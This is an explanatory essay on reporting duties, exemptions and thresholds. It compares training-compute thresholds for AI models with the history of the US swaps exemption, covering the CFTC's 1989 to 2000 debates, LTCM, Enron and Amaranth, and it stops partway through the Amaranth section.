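# Exemptions from reporting duties for opaque technologies, and the thresholds proposed for AI training compute

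## What a reporting duty, an exemption and a threshold are

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give a public authority specified information, either at set times or after a particular event. Banks file returns on their lending, airlines report accidents, and since 2023 governments have begun to place similar duties on companies that train very large AI models. Few such duties apply to everyone. An exemption frees a class of firms, products or activities from a duty that would otherwise apply. Legislators often define an exemption by a threshold, a measured size at which the duty begins.

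Deciding whether to require reports is hardest when outsiders cannot see the activity. An inspector can sample a factory's smoke from outside the fence before any law obliges the owner to report emissions, but cannot observe a contract that two banks have agreed in private or a training run inside a company's own data centre. The firms that would have to report hold most of the evidence on whether a duty is worthwhile, so the regulator has to decide before seeing it.

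A regulator can also discover a pointless duty more easily than a dangerous exemption. A few years of uninformative reports will show that a duty is pointless, but a regulator that exempts something dangerous receives no reports and learns of the mistake through an accident or a leak, if at all. This is a reason to require reports early, though hardly a decisive one, since officials who draft a duty in ignorance may request the wrong information, and they still have to read the reports. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports. They think the benefits probably far exceed that cost.

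### Reports, licences, standards and disclosure

A reporting duty requires a firm to give an authority information but leaves the firm free to carry on. A licence stops the firm from starting until the authority agrees. Bommasani and colleagues describe a US Clean Air Act programme under which a chemical plant needs a permit if it could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The threshold is 250 tons for plants in industries that the programme does not single out. A safety standard limits the product itself. US law, for example, caps lead in the accessible parts of children's products at 100 parts per million. Public disclosure sends information to customers, rivals and journalists as well as officials, which may make firms more guarded about what they write. A reporting duty can avoid that problem if the authority keeps the reports confidential.

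These instruments need different amounts of administration. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examined the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing for AI. A summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, notes that licensing calls for a dedicated agency and for eligibility criteria or standards for testing before sale, all of which would take months or years to set up. It adds that many of the same concerns apply to the lighter regimes. Even a bare duty to report incidents requires somebody to define an incident and decide who must file, what the filing must contain and which agencies may read it. Still, an objection to licensing does not automatically apply to reporting, and arguments about exemptions often go wrong by treating the two as the same.

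### Ways to exempt

The most familiar exemptions are based on the size of a firm. US employers with at most ten employees need not keep certain logs of work injuries, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are not covered by the record-keeping rules of the Fair Labor Standards Act. The usual reason is that paperwork has a fixed cost, which weighs more on a small firm. This reason rests on the assumption that small firms do little harm. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, where companies with few employees can build very influential models, and they caution against customary measures such as head count.

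A legislator can instead exempt a kind of product. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts openly released models from some transparency obligations unless they pose systemic risk. Such an exemption has to define the products it covers, which gives firms a reason to design products that fit the definition.

A third approach depends on who the parties to a contract are. The argument is that if both are large and expert, they can hire lawyers, judge the risks and look after themselves, so the state need not watch. This is a reasonable argument about protecting the two parties, but it is much weaker for the people who lose money when one of them fails, because they had no part in the contract and never judged its risks.

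Finally, the law may leave the matter to a regulator's discretion. An official can then exempt a firm that a general rule covers by accident, or include one that the rule leaves out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites such a provision in the AI Act, under which a developer whose model crosses the act's threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Discretion handles unusual cases better than a fixed rule does, but it depends on the official having good information, which is scarce when the activity is opaque.

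### A threshold and its two errors

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which an activity gets more scrutiny if some quantity exceeds a set value. A threshold is therefore a classifier, like a medical test that sorts people into "ill" or "well" by a single number. Like the test, it can err by flagging harmless activity or missing dangerous activity.

An invented example shows how the errors trade off. Ten firms, A to J, store a flammable solvent. A has 100 tonnes, B has 90, and so on down to J, which has 10. Four of the firms (A, B, D and G) store it so carelessly that a fire would reach the houses next door. The regulator wants reports from those four.

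With the threshold at 85 tonnes, only A and B report. No harmless firm has to report, but the regulator misses two dangerous ones, D and G. At 65 tonnes, C and D report as well. D is dangerous, but C is harmless, so its report is useless, and the regulator still misses G. At 35 tonnes, all four dangerous firms report, but so do three harmless ones.

Now suppose the regulator cannot measure the tanks and counts employees instead. Ranked from most employees to fewest, the firms are C, A, E, F, D, H, I, B, J, G. The table compares the two rules when the same number of firms must report under each.

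| Firms reporting | By tonnes: harmless caught | By tonnes: dangerous missed | By staff: harmless caught | By staff: dangerous missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The staff rule does worse on both errors in every row. Even with a different threshold, it could cover all four dangerous firms only by making all ten report, because G, one of the four, has the fewest employees.

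Where the line should go depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a missed dangerous firm does 5 units of harm and a needless report does 1. Under the tonnage rule, the highest, middle and lowest lines then lead to 10, 6 and 3 units of harm, so the lowest line is best. If the duty were instead a licence that did 10 units of harm to each harmless firm, the totals would be 10, 15 and 30, and the highest line would be best. Heim and Koessler state the general rule that, all else equal, the stricter the requirement, the higher the threshold should be.

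The example is unrealistic in one respect, because it lists the dangerous firms and no regulator has that list. A regulator with its threshold at 65 tonnes would learn that A, B and D are dangerous and that C is not. It might well conclude that dangerous firms become less common as tanks get smaller and that the threshold is about right. It would be correct about the trend but would still know nothing about G.

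Tonnes and staff are both proxies, measurable things that stand in for the risk the law is aimed at. A proxy should above all be closely linked to the risk, but other properties matter too. Bommasani and colleagues ask how early anyone can know the number, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because a firm that alone decides whether a law applies to it may decide that it does not, and they cite an AI rule in New York where this seems to have happened widely. Heim and Koessler add that a proxy should be hard to game. For example, a firm could split its solvent between two subsidiaries and drop below the threshold without reducing the danger.

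Coverage is the share of an activity, or of its risk, that lies above the threshold. It depends heavily on what one counts. In the example, a threshold of 65 tonnes covers 40% of the firms, 62% of the solvent and 75% of the dangerous sites.

### Training compute

For AI models, legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the proxy. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (an addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point). FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures how many of these operations hardware performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can run at 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

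A developer can estimate the total from two facts about a language model. One is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments of text, on which the developer trains it. The estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that running a token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each value should change. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4 per parameter, because it computes corrections both for the parameters and for the signals passing between layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020)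 used the same estimate, and *UberWeb* (2026) still calls it the standard approximation. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for any given token, so for those one counts only the active parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is

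6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is also the figure that Meta reports. The result lies between 10^25, the line in the EU's AI Act, and 10^26, the line in a 2023 US executive order and in later state laws. It is nearly four times the lower figure and a little over a third of the higher one.

The formula leaves out some work, chiefly the operations that relate each token to the others around it, which grow with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the simple estimate for this model with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 and put the gap at about 6%. That is small compared with the tenfold difference between the two legal thresholds.

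One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieved and the time they ran. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Assuming they achieved 40% of that speed, the chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is within the two to four months that the study gives as the usual training time for leading models.

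The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and allow an error of 30%. This tolerance makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, because the range runs from about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25. It could matter near a threshold of 10^25, since a developer that reported 8 × 10^24 might have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error.

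It is less clear which computing to count than how to count it. The Llama figure covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times. The European Commission also counts later training and the computing used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing used to generate all 100 counts.

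Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk through three imperfect correlations. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, prediction with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through these steps, then in a simple linear model compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5.

### Swaps and notional amounts

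Finance also has a measure of size that is an imperfect guide to danger. An over-the-counter (OTC) derivative is a contract that two parties agree privately instead of on an exchange, and its value depends on a price, rate or event. A swap is an OTC derivative in which the parties exchange payments.

A firm that has borrowed $100 million at a floating interest rate and fears that rates will rise might sign a five-year swap with a bank. Each year the firm pays the bank 4% of $100 million, and the bank pays the firm the floating rate on the same sum. If the floating rate is 5% in the first year, the bank owes $5 million and the firm owes $4 million, so the bank pays the difference of $1 million. If the rate is 3%, the firm pays the bank $1 million. The two parties never exchange the $100 million, which is called the notional amount and is used only to calculate their payments.

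If the bank fails, the firm stands to lose the swap's market value, which is roughly what it would have to pay for a replacement. Suppose that after the first year everybody expects the floating rate to stay at 5%. The firm would then expect to receive $1 million a year for four more years, which is worth about $3.5 million today.

Notional amounts can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate risk. If the bank signs an equal and opposite swap with another client, its notional total doubles to $200 million while its exposure to interest rates nearly disappears, though either client could still default. By contrast, a credit default swap pays out if a named borrower or security defaults, so a bank that has sold such protection on $100 million of bonds may owe the full $100 million if the bonds become worthless.

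The choice of measure also affects coverage in the real market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, collects figures twice a year from 65 large dealers and estimates the rest. According to the BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025*, those dealers accounted for 89% of the notional amount outstanding worldwide but only 67% of the gross market value. A reporting rule confined to the 65 would therefore miss about 11% of the market by notional amount and about 33% by gross market value.

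## 1989 to 2000: how the US swaps market came to be exempted

In a futures contract, two parties agree today on the price at which they will trade something later. When Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1974, it put nearly all such contracts under the new agency and allowed people to trade them only on exchanges the agency supervised. The swaps market grew up outside those exchanges in the 1980s, so its private trades were unlawful if swaps counted as futures.

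Swaps closely resembled futures. Brooksley Born's 1998 testimony to a House committee as chair of the CFTC, *The Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, describes a firm that has borrowed at a floating rate and wants a fixed one. It can sell a series of interest-rate futures on an exchange or sign a swap with a bank, and either gives it a fixed cost. The Commodity Exchange Act covered any contract "in the character of" a future. Jickling's 2003 briefing for Congress, *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, concludes that on a plain reading this included swaps, and that a court that agreed might have voided trillions of dollars of contracts.

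The party losing money on a swap would have been the one to ask a court to rule. The firm in the earlier example pays a bank 4% on a notional $100 million and receives the floating rate. If that rate fell to 2% and stayed there, the firm would owe $2 million a year and would have good reason to argue that the swap had been illegal from the start. The bank would probably have signed an opposite swap with another client, and it would still have to pay on that one.

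Congress had dealt with a version of this problem in 1974, when it left private trading in foreign currency and government securities outside the act at the Treasury's request. The traders were mostly banks and large companies that did not need a small investor's protections. In *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, his testimony as Federal Reserve chairman at the same hearing as Born, Alan Greenspan (1998) notes that the Treasury did not foresee the growth of swaps on interest rates and commodity prices, so its amendment did not cover them.

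The CFTC did nothing about swaps for most of the 1980s. Jickling (2003) explains in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* that the big swap dealers were banks and securities firms, not the futures brokers who registered with the CFTC. Bank regulators were relaxed about swaps, perhaps because the income was welcome after heavy losses on lending. Securities firms tended to put their swaps business into affiliates over which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had little authority.

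### The 1989 safe harbour and the 1993 exemption

In July 1989 the CFTC issued a policy statement describing the swaps it would not regulate. A swap qualified for this safe harbour if its terms were individually tailored, it was connected with the parties' line of business, and nobody marketed it to the general public. Unlike traders on an exchange, the parties also had to do without offsetting trades to close a position and without a clearing organisation or margin system to guarantee payment. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), which restates these terms, adds that the statement covered only swaps settled in cash. The statement set out the agency's own policy, but it could not stop a customer with a losing swap from going to court.

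In 1992 Congress provided a firmer legal basis by giving the CFTC the power to exempt any class of contract from the exchange-trading requirement and almost everything else in the act. The CFTC first had to find that the exchange-trading requirement should not apply to the contracts, that only "appropriate persons" would enter into them, that the exemption would not materially hinder its own work or that of the exchanges, and that it would serve the public interest. The agency could also attach conditions. This power made it much less urgent to decide whether swaps were futures, because an exempted swap was lawful either way.

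The CFTC used the power in January 1993 and backdated the exemption to October 1974. To qualify, a contract had to fit the agency's definition of a swap, and both parties had to be "eligible swap participants". The parties had to be free to negotiate the main economic terms, such as the notional amount, dates and rates, so standardised, interchangeable contracts did not qualify. Each party's creditworthiness had to matter to the other. This ruled out a clearing house, which stands between the two parties and pays if either defaults. The parties also could not trade the swap on a facility where many participants could accept one another's offers.

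Under the rule on eligible participants, a company qualified if it had total assets above $10 million, or a net worth of $1 million if the swap was connected with its business. An individual needed more than $10 million in assets. Banks, insurers and governments qualified at any size, and "governments" included every local authority, even a small school district. The CFTC explains that it used assets and net worth as indications of financial sophistication. They were proxies for a party's ability to look after itself. Eligibility did not depend on the size of a party's swap positions or the harm its failure might do to others.

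The remaining conditions were meant to prevent an unregulated exchange from developing under the exemption. Unfortunately, they also made swaps harder to observe. Exchanges publish prices and clearing houses record who owes what, but a swap could keep its exemption only if it used neither.

The CFTC kept its power to punish fraud and manipulation in exempted swaps, but it required no registration, capital, records or reports from the traders. It could pursue a fraud if somebody complained, but it had no routine way of finding one. Congress had also asked the agency to study the wider market, and Born recalls that in 1993 the agency concluded that regulation needed no fundamental change.

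### Growth and early warnings

Much of what the CFTC knew about the size of the market came from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body. According to the survey the CFTC quotes, the notional amount of interest-rate swaps, currency swaps and interest-rate options was $28.7 trillion in mid-1997. That was 154% more than at the end of 1994, which implies an earlier total of about $11.3 trillion. The survey counted 633,316 contracts at the end of 1996, averaging roughly $40 million each.

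Born points out that even these figures were incomplete, because they covered only ISDA's members and three kinds of contract. Jickling cites an official BIS count of $81.4 trillion for the whole OTC market in June 1999, though some of the difference may reflect the wider scope rather than growth. He also cites an industry newsletter's estimate that ten institutions held 45% of the market at the end of 1998. The top twenty held 64%, up from 50% in 1995.

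The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, put the market value of OTC derivatives at about 3% of their notional value. The CFTC used that percentage to estimate a worldwide market value of over $860 billion in mid-1997.

Officials had worried about this market well before 1998. In *From bombs to boons*, a study of how US regulators talked about derivatives, Lockwood (2020) traces the alarm to a speech about the danger to the whole financial system by E. Gerald Corrigan, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The GAO, which issued its warning in 1994, and the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers and officials, followed with reports that disagreed about how derivatives affected financial stability. A second GAO report, in 1997, identified 360 substantial losses by end-users, the companies, funds and public bodies that buy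 derivatives from dealers. Of these losses, 209 (58%), totalling an estimated $3.2 billion, involved concerns about how the dealer had sold the contract.

### What the CFTC asked in May 1998

On 7 May 1998 the CFTC issued a concept release, a document in which an agency invites comment before proposing a rule. The release contained 75 questions. The commissioners wrote that they had "no preconceived result in mind", that the current exemptions remained in force, and that any new restrictions would not apply to existing contracts.

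The CFTC asked whether it should relax the 1993 conditions, which hindered the London Clearing House's plan to clear swaps and other firms' plans for trading systems. It also asked whether to add capital requirements for dealers, internal controls and rules on sales practices, and whether dealers should register, or at least file a notice identifying themselves.

The CFTC asked very little about reporting. Question 70 was whether market participants should report to the agency and, if so, who should report and what the reports should contain. Question 69 was a similar question about recordkeeping. In an earlier question, the CFTC raised the possibility that dealers might report or disclose their finances instead of meeting capital requirements. It added that it would try to accept reports firms already filed with other agencies, so the extra paperwork might have been modest.

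A few firms were already reporting voluntarily. The Derivatives Policy Group, formed by six large investment firms, sent the CFTC quarterly figures for every member except Credit Suisse First Boston. Each firm listed its 20 largest exposures, giving each counterparty's credit rating and industry but not its name. The agency could therefore see that a dealer had lent heavily to some fund, but not whether other dealers had listed the same fund.

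The commission voted three to one to issue the release. Barbara Holum, who dissented, agreed that the exemptions deserved a review but thought her colleagues had gone beyond that into kinds of regulation that might not suit an OTC market.

The Treasury Secretary, Robert Rubin, and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the SEC responded the same day. They expressed "grave concerns", questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and said they were prepared to seek legislation. The Treasury's under secretary, John Hawke, presented their joint proposal to the House banking committee in July. At the same hearing, Greenspan supported a standstill on new CFTC rules for OTC derivatives as a "minimalist approach". An official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told the committee that the release "invites uncertainty" about the legal status of some derivatives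 (OCC, 1998).

The committee was also considering a bill, H.R. 4062, that would have required the CFTC to get the Treasury Secretary's approval before proposing a rule on swaps. Born objected that this would end the agency's independence and might stop it from prosecuting fraud or acting in a crisis. The bill would also have created an eight-member group to review the law on derivatives, with three seats for the Treasury and one for the CFTC. The SEC, however, would have been free to finish the rules it had proposed in December 1997 for very large OTC dealers. InvestmentNews reported that the CFTC's members voted unanimously that summer to suspend their moves to regulate OTC derivatives until Congress returned in the new year, except in an emergency.

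### Whether the CFTC had the authority

The Treasury had told a House subcommittee in June that the CFTC had no statutory authority over swaps. Born answered that the 1974 law covered futures and options wherever people traded them, and that jurisdiction therefore depended on the nature of a contract, not its venue. She did not claim that every swap was a future, and she accepted that other agencies were responsible for parts of the market.

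She could also cite a 1994 letter to Congress about the swap exemptions from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consists of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. In it, the group assured Congress that the CFTC's authority to impose conditions "can always be drawn upon" if further constraints proved necessary. Four years later, three of those four offices were disputing that authority or trying to suspend its use.

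Born seems to have had the better case on the wording of the law, and Jickling reads it the same way. But the CFTC had left the market largely alone for a decade while the sums at stake grew enormous, and this counted against her. There is also some tension in her opponents' position, because nothing in the release could have made swaps illegal if they were plainly outside the act. The fear of legal uncertainty made sense only if a court might agree that some swaps were futures.

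### The arguments for exemption and the replies

Greenspan made the fullest case for leaving swaps alone. He said Congress had written the act with grain in mind. A trader who bought enough of a harvest could corner the market and force people who had promised to deliver wheat to buy it at his price. Greenspan argued that nobody could do this with dollars or government bonds, because their supply is very large and constantly replenished. He added that most OTC contracts settled in cash and that outsiders did not use their prices, so a distorted price would not harm anyone outside the contract.

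This argument is persuasive for interest-rate swaps. Greenspan admitted that supply was limited for equity swaps and some credit derivatives, though he thought there was little to gain from a corner there either. Born mentioned a case outside finance, in which the CFTC had imposed $150 million in penalties and restitution on the Sumitomo Corporation for manipulating copper markets, partly through OTC derivatives. But the argument concerns only manipulation. Another reason to want reports of positions was to find out whether one firm's failure would bring down others.

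Greenspan also argued that the parties were professionals who could protect themselves. They checked one another's credit, set limits on their exposure, took collateral, and insisted that dealers have a credit rating of A or better. If a dealer deceived them, they could sue under ordinary contract law. The CFTC replied in the release that many new users had entered the market since 1993 and varied in sophistication. Born cited the fraud charges against an affiliate of Bankers Trust over derivatives sold to Procter & Gamble and Gibson Greetings, neither of them a naive small investor. She also cited the $400 million that Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay Orange County, California, over derivatives sales that she blamed for the county's bankruptcy. The GAO's findings also cast doubt on how well the parties protected themselves. About half of end-users believed that their dealer owed them a special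 duty of care in at least some transactions, while dealers' groups insisted that each side was responsible for itself unless the parties agreed otherwise.

The officials who feared legal uncertainty had identified a real problem, because the market no longer met all the conditions that made it lawful. According to Jickling, by 2000 many financial swaps were standardised and interchangeable, and the market as a whole satisfied only the condition about eligible participants. Born agreed that swaps outside the exemption were at risk, including under state gambling laws, and gave this as a reason to review the exemption. She denied that the review had caused harm. Her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none, and she did not believe that an agency could disrupt a market worth trillions by asking questions. Legal certainty is in any case a weak argument against reporting, because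 a rule can declare a contract valid and also require somebody to report it.

Many people in the industry and in government feared that business would move abroad. Greenspan mentioned an electronic service that planned to broker interest-rate contracts but might not offer them in the United States because of the act. In February 2000 he warned the Senate banking committee of "a real risk" that markets, profits and jobs would go to foreign jurisdictions. Jickling notes that there were precedents among exchanges. Singapore dominated trading in futures on Japanese share indices, and London had been the centre for futures on German government bonds.

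Born replied that nobody had given the CFTC any empirical evidence that the release had driven business offshore. Jickling suggests that strong regulation can also attract traders, who care about a market's integrity as well as its costs. Greenspan's warnings about firms leaving were largely about central trading and clearing, which the 1993 conditions prohibited, and the CFTC could have lifted that prohibition while requiring reports. Opponents of reporting also argued that a duty imposed by the United States alone would push dealers overseas. This was a stronger argument, because the swaps market was international. However, Lockwood observes that most major dealers were within reach of US regulators and that the standard contract specified either New York or English law, so leaving may not have been easy.

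Greenspan put most weight on market discipline. He argued that a dealer depended on its reputation, and that the fear of losing it was "far more powerful" than the threat of a lawsuit. He acknowledged that no major fall in asset prices had tested the counterparties' risk management since 1994, and he had "no doubt" that derivatives losses would mushroom in the next downturn. He still saw no reason to question the stability of the market. Born countered with Greenspan's own remark from May that nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was "until we have it really tested". Market discipline also requires lenders to know roughly what a borrower owes, and here each lender saw only its own contracts.

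That left existing supervision. Greenspan accepted that banking and securities regulators should supervise the soundness of derivatives dealers, and he thought this was enough for contracts between professionals. Born replied that parts of the market were within the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, so if Congress prevented the CFTC from acting, no other regulator could act there in an emergency. Supervision also had a gap where securities firms kept their swaps in affiliates. Even a perfectly supervised bank could tell its supervisor only about its own dealings with a customer.

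### Long-Term Capital Management

Two months after that hearing, on 23 September 1998, the Treasury informed the CFTC that Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was in trouble. LTCM was a hedge fund, an investment fund for very wealthy and sophisticated investors. On 1 October Born testified to the House banking committee about what her agency had known (CFTC, 1998). She had no official figures for the fund's positions and borrowing, so she relied on press reports.

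According to those reports, LTCM's capital had fallen below $1 billion. It had invested in securities worth as much as $125 billion and held derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion, most of them OTC swaps. The securities were worth about 125 times its remaining capital, so a 0.8% fall in their value, if nothing offset it, would have wiped out that capital. Born put the derivatives at as much as 1,300 times capital, but that ratio uses their notional value, and both ratios use the capital left after heavy losses. The fund's creditors, which included some of the largest banks in the United States and Europe, evidently thought the danger was real, since they reportedly agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

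The CFTC had some information about LTCM, which had to register with the agency because it traded on US futures exchanges. The agency received LTCM's exchange positions every day. Those reports were full and accurate, and they were reassuring because LTCM was promptly paying its margin, the money that exchanges demand from traders as prices move. But no federal agency received reports on LTCM's OTC derivatives. The annual accounts it filed with the CFTC did not fully reveal them either, because firms usually left derivatives off the balance sheet.

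Its lenders knew little more. LTCM apparently refused on principle to give swap dealers any initial margin, and the dealers reportedly accepted this without full information about how much it had borrowed elsewhere. These dealers were the sophisticated parties whose caution was supposed to make regulation unnecessary. They may well have been careful about each contract, but they didn't know how much LTCM had borrowed in total.

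A duty to report might not have prevented the crisis, because somebody would still have had to add up LTCM's positions, recognise the danger and find a legal power to act on it. But reports would have shown whether other funds were in the same condition, which Born could not say in October. The CFTC could only begin asking about other large hedge funds on its register after the Treasury's call.

Congress was then about to restrict the agency further. A provision that House and Senate negotiators had added to a farm spending bill would stop the CFTC from proposing or adopting new rules on swaps until 30 March 1999, except in limited circumstances. The Treasury still supported the provision after LTCM's rescue, arguing that less legal uncertainty meant less risk to the financial system.

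### The 1999 reports and the 2000 Act

The President's Working Group produced two reports in 1999, both of which Jickling describes. The first, in April, was about hedge funds and LTCM. The group recommended new disclosure requirements because the failure of one heavily indebted speculator could disrupt the whole financial system. It noted that the trading desks of large banks and securities firms used the same strategies and posed the same risks.

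The second report, in November, dealt with the legal status of OTC derivatives. By then William Rainer had replaced Born at the CFTC, and the four agencies were unanimous. They recommended that Congress exclude swaps from the Commodity Exchange Act, provided that small investors stayed out of the market and the contracts did not involve physical commodities in finite supply. The agencies argued that the parties could protect themselves and that in 20 years nobody had observed anyone using swaps to manipulate interest or exchange rates. They also wanted to allow exchange-like trading and clearing, with a regulator overseeing the clearing houses.

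The members of the Working Group considered exemption compatible with reporting. In November they also recommended that unregulated derivatives dealers disclose certain financial information to regulators, so that officials would notice trouble in an affiliate before it threatened the regulated parent company.

In a rule notice, the CFTC (2000) describes its own proposed reforms, which would have let exempt swaps be standardised and some of them be cleared. The reforms would also have stopped a party from cancelling a swap merely because the swap had broken a condition of the exemption. This would have removed much of the danger that a party losing money on a swap might use the courts to get out of it, while keeping swaps under the CFTC's authority.

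Congress preferred a statute, and the House passed a version in October 2000, but the Senate's bill never reached a floor vote. After negotiations with regulators, members of both houses introduced identical new bills on 14 December, and Congress folded the text into a large spending measure. Jickling dates the final passage to 20 December, although the CFTC (2000) welcomed the act "as adopted" on the 15th. President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act on 21 December. According to the CFTC's published history, the agency withdrew most of its own new rules the same day.

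The act divided derivatives by what they were based on. Contracts on agricultural commodities had to stay on regulated exchanges. Contracts on financial products and indicators, such as interest rates, fell outside the Commodity Exchange Act if both parties were "eligible contract participants", a class that resembled the eligible participants of 1993. Everything else, in practice mainly energy and metals, went into an intermediate category. Eligible parties could trade these contracts privately, but some of the rules against fraud and manipulation still applied. Some of the later losses at the hedge fund Amaranth and the insurer AIG came from contracts in these exempted markets.

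| | 1993 exemption | 2000 Act, financial swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | CFTC rule, which the agency could change | Statute |
| Standardised terms | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Clearing house | Not allowed | Allowed, under a regulator that the operator chose |
| Exchange-like trading | Not allowed | Allowed on electronic facilities |
| CFTC's powers against fraud and manipulation | Kept | Removed |
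| Routine position reports to the CFTC | None | None |

In its statement of 15 December, the CFTC claimed that Congress had "effectively implemented" the Working Group's recommendations. That was true of the recommendations on exemption, but Jickling points out that the act contained no disclosure requirement for unregulated dealers. Congress also did not pass a separate bill that would have required the largest hedge funds to send the Federal Reserve quarterly reports on the size and riskiness of their positions.

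Lockwood attributes the exemption to a change in how regulators thought about risk. In the early 1990s they saw derivatives as something that might spread a crisis, but by the end of the decade they saw them mainly as tools for managing risk and keeping markets liquid. She cautions that public statements do not reveal what officials believed. The two 1999 reports suggest that the change was incomplete, since the Working Group was still asking for information from hedge funds and dealers a year before Congress passed the act without requiring it.

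Permitting the use of clearing houses and exchanges might have made the market more visible even without a reporting duty. Jickling was sceptical, because the dominant dealers had reason to resist changes that would weaken their position. Two years after the act became law, neither clearing houses nor exchanges had displaced much of the private dealer market.

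## 2000 to 2010: what regulators could not see in the exempted markets

The first trouble in the exempted markets came in energy. Under the 2000 Act, large traders could deal in gas and electricity contracts privately or on an electronic exchange, and the CFTC had almost no power to supervise this trading. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports in *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) that Congress added these provisions at the request of Enron, a Houston energy company, and others. Critics called the provisions the "Enron loophole".

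### Enron and the Western power crisis

Enron ran a website, EnronOnline, on which it was the buyer or the seller in every trade. The act exempted platforms of this kind, and a separate provision exempted electronic exchanges on which many large traders dealt with one another. It was unclear how much law still applied. One part of the act kept the prohibitions on fraud and manipulation for privately traded energy contracts, but another excluded energy swaps from the law altogether if the parties had negotiated them individually. The CFTC's staff counted negotiating the price as individual negotiation, so this exclusion might have covered nearly all energy swaps.

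Electricity prices in California and nearby states soared in 2000 and 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power and interstate gas, investigated, and its staff issued their final report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets*, in March 2003. A summary of the findings (FERC, 2020) states that Enron and other companies had used trading strategies that broke the anti-gaming rules of California's organised power markets. The 2003 report also states that companies had tried to manipulate published gas price indices. Some had reported false prices, and some had made wash trades, in which a trader in effect deals with itself to create an appearance of business.

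FERC therefore lacked a reliable record of what gas had sold for. Its staff trusted the indices so little that they wanted to calculate refunds for electricity buyers from prices in gas-producing areas plus the cost of transport. Enron knew much more, because it was a party to every trade on EnronOnline.

A duty to report each trade would have made false prices harder to report, because a trader who invented a price would have needed someone else to report the same one. It would also have made wash trades easier to find. But reports on exempt contracts would have revealed only part of the problem, because much of the gaming took place in power markets that FERC already supervised. FERC's *Western Energy Crisis Settlements* also blames drought, inadequate infrastructure and a badly designed market, which reporting could not have fixed. The 2000 Act cannot have started the crisis, which began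 months before President Clinton signed it. As part of its response in 2003, FERC planned to consider monitoring and reporting requirements for companies that traded gas and power.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Stout (2011), in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, argues that its managers committed accounting fraud to hide losses from speculating in energy derivatives, and that the 2000 Act had made those losses possible. This is hard to accept in full, because the Act was less than a year old when Enron failed. A company willing to falsify its accounts also might not have sent honest reports to the CFTC, although the companies on the other side of its trades would have had no reason to falsify theirs.

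### Amaranth and the two gas markets

In 2006, Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund with about $8 billion, bet heavily on natural gas. It traded on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), a regulated futures exchange, and the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic market that qualified for the exemption. A gas future on NYMEX and a gas swap on ICE were nearly the same bet, because the swap settled at the future's final price. The Senate subcommittee obtained millions of trading records from the two exchanges, Amaranth and other traders, and found that prices on NYMEX and ICE were virtually identical until the last half hour of a contract's life.

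The two exchanges had very different duties. The firms that cleared trades on NYMEX had to tell the CFTC every day about any trader with at least 200 gas contracts. The CFTC estimated that its reports on large traders covered 70% to 90% of the outstanding contracts in any market. NYMEX also reviewed any trader with more than 12,000 contracts for a single delivery month and could order it to reduce its position. During a contract's last three trading days, a trader could hold no more than 1,000 contracts unless NYMEX granted an exemption.

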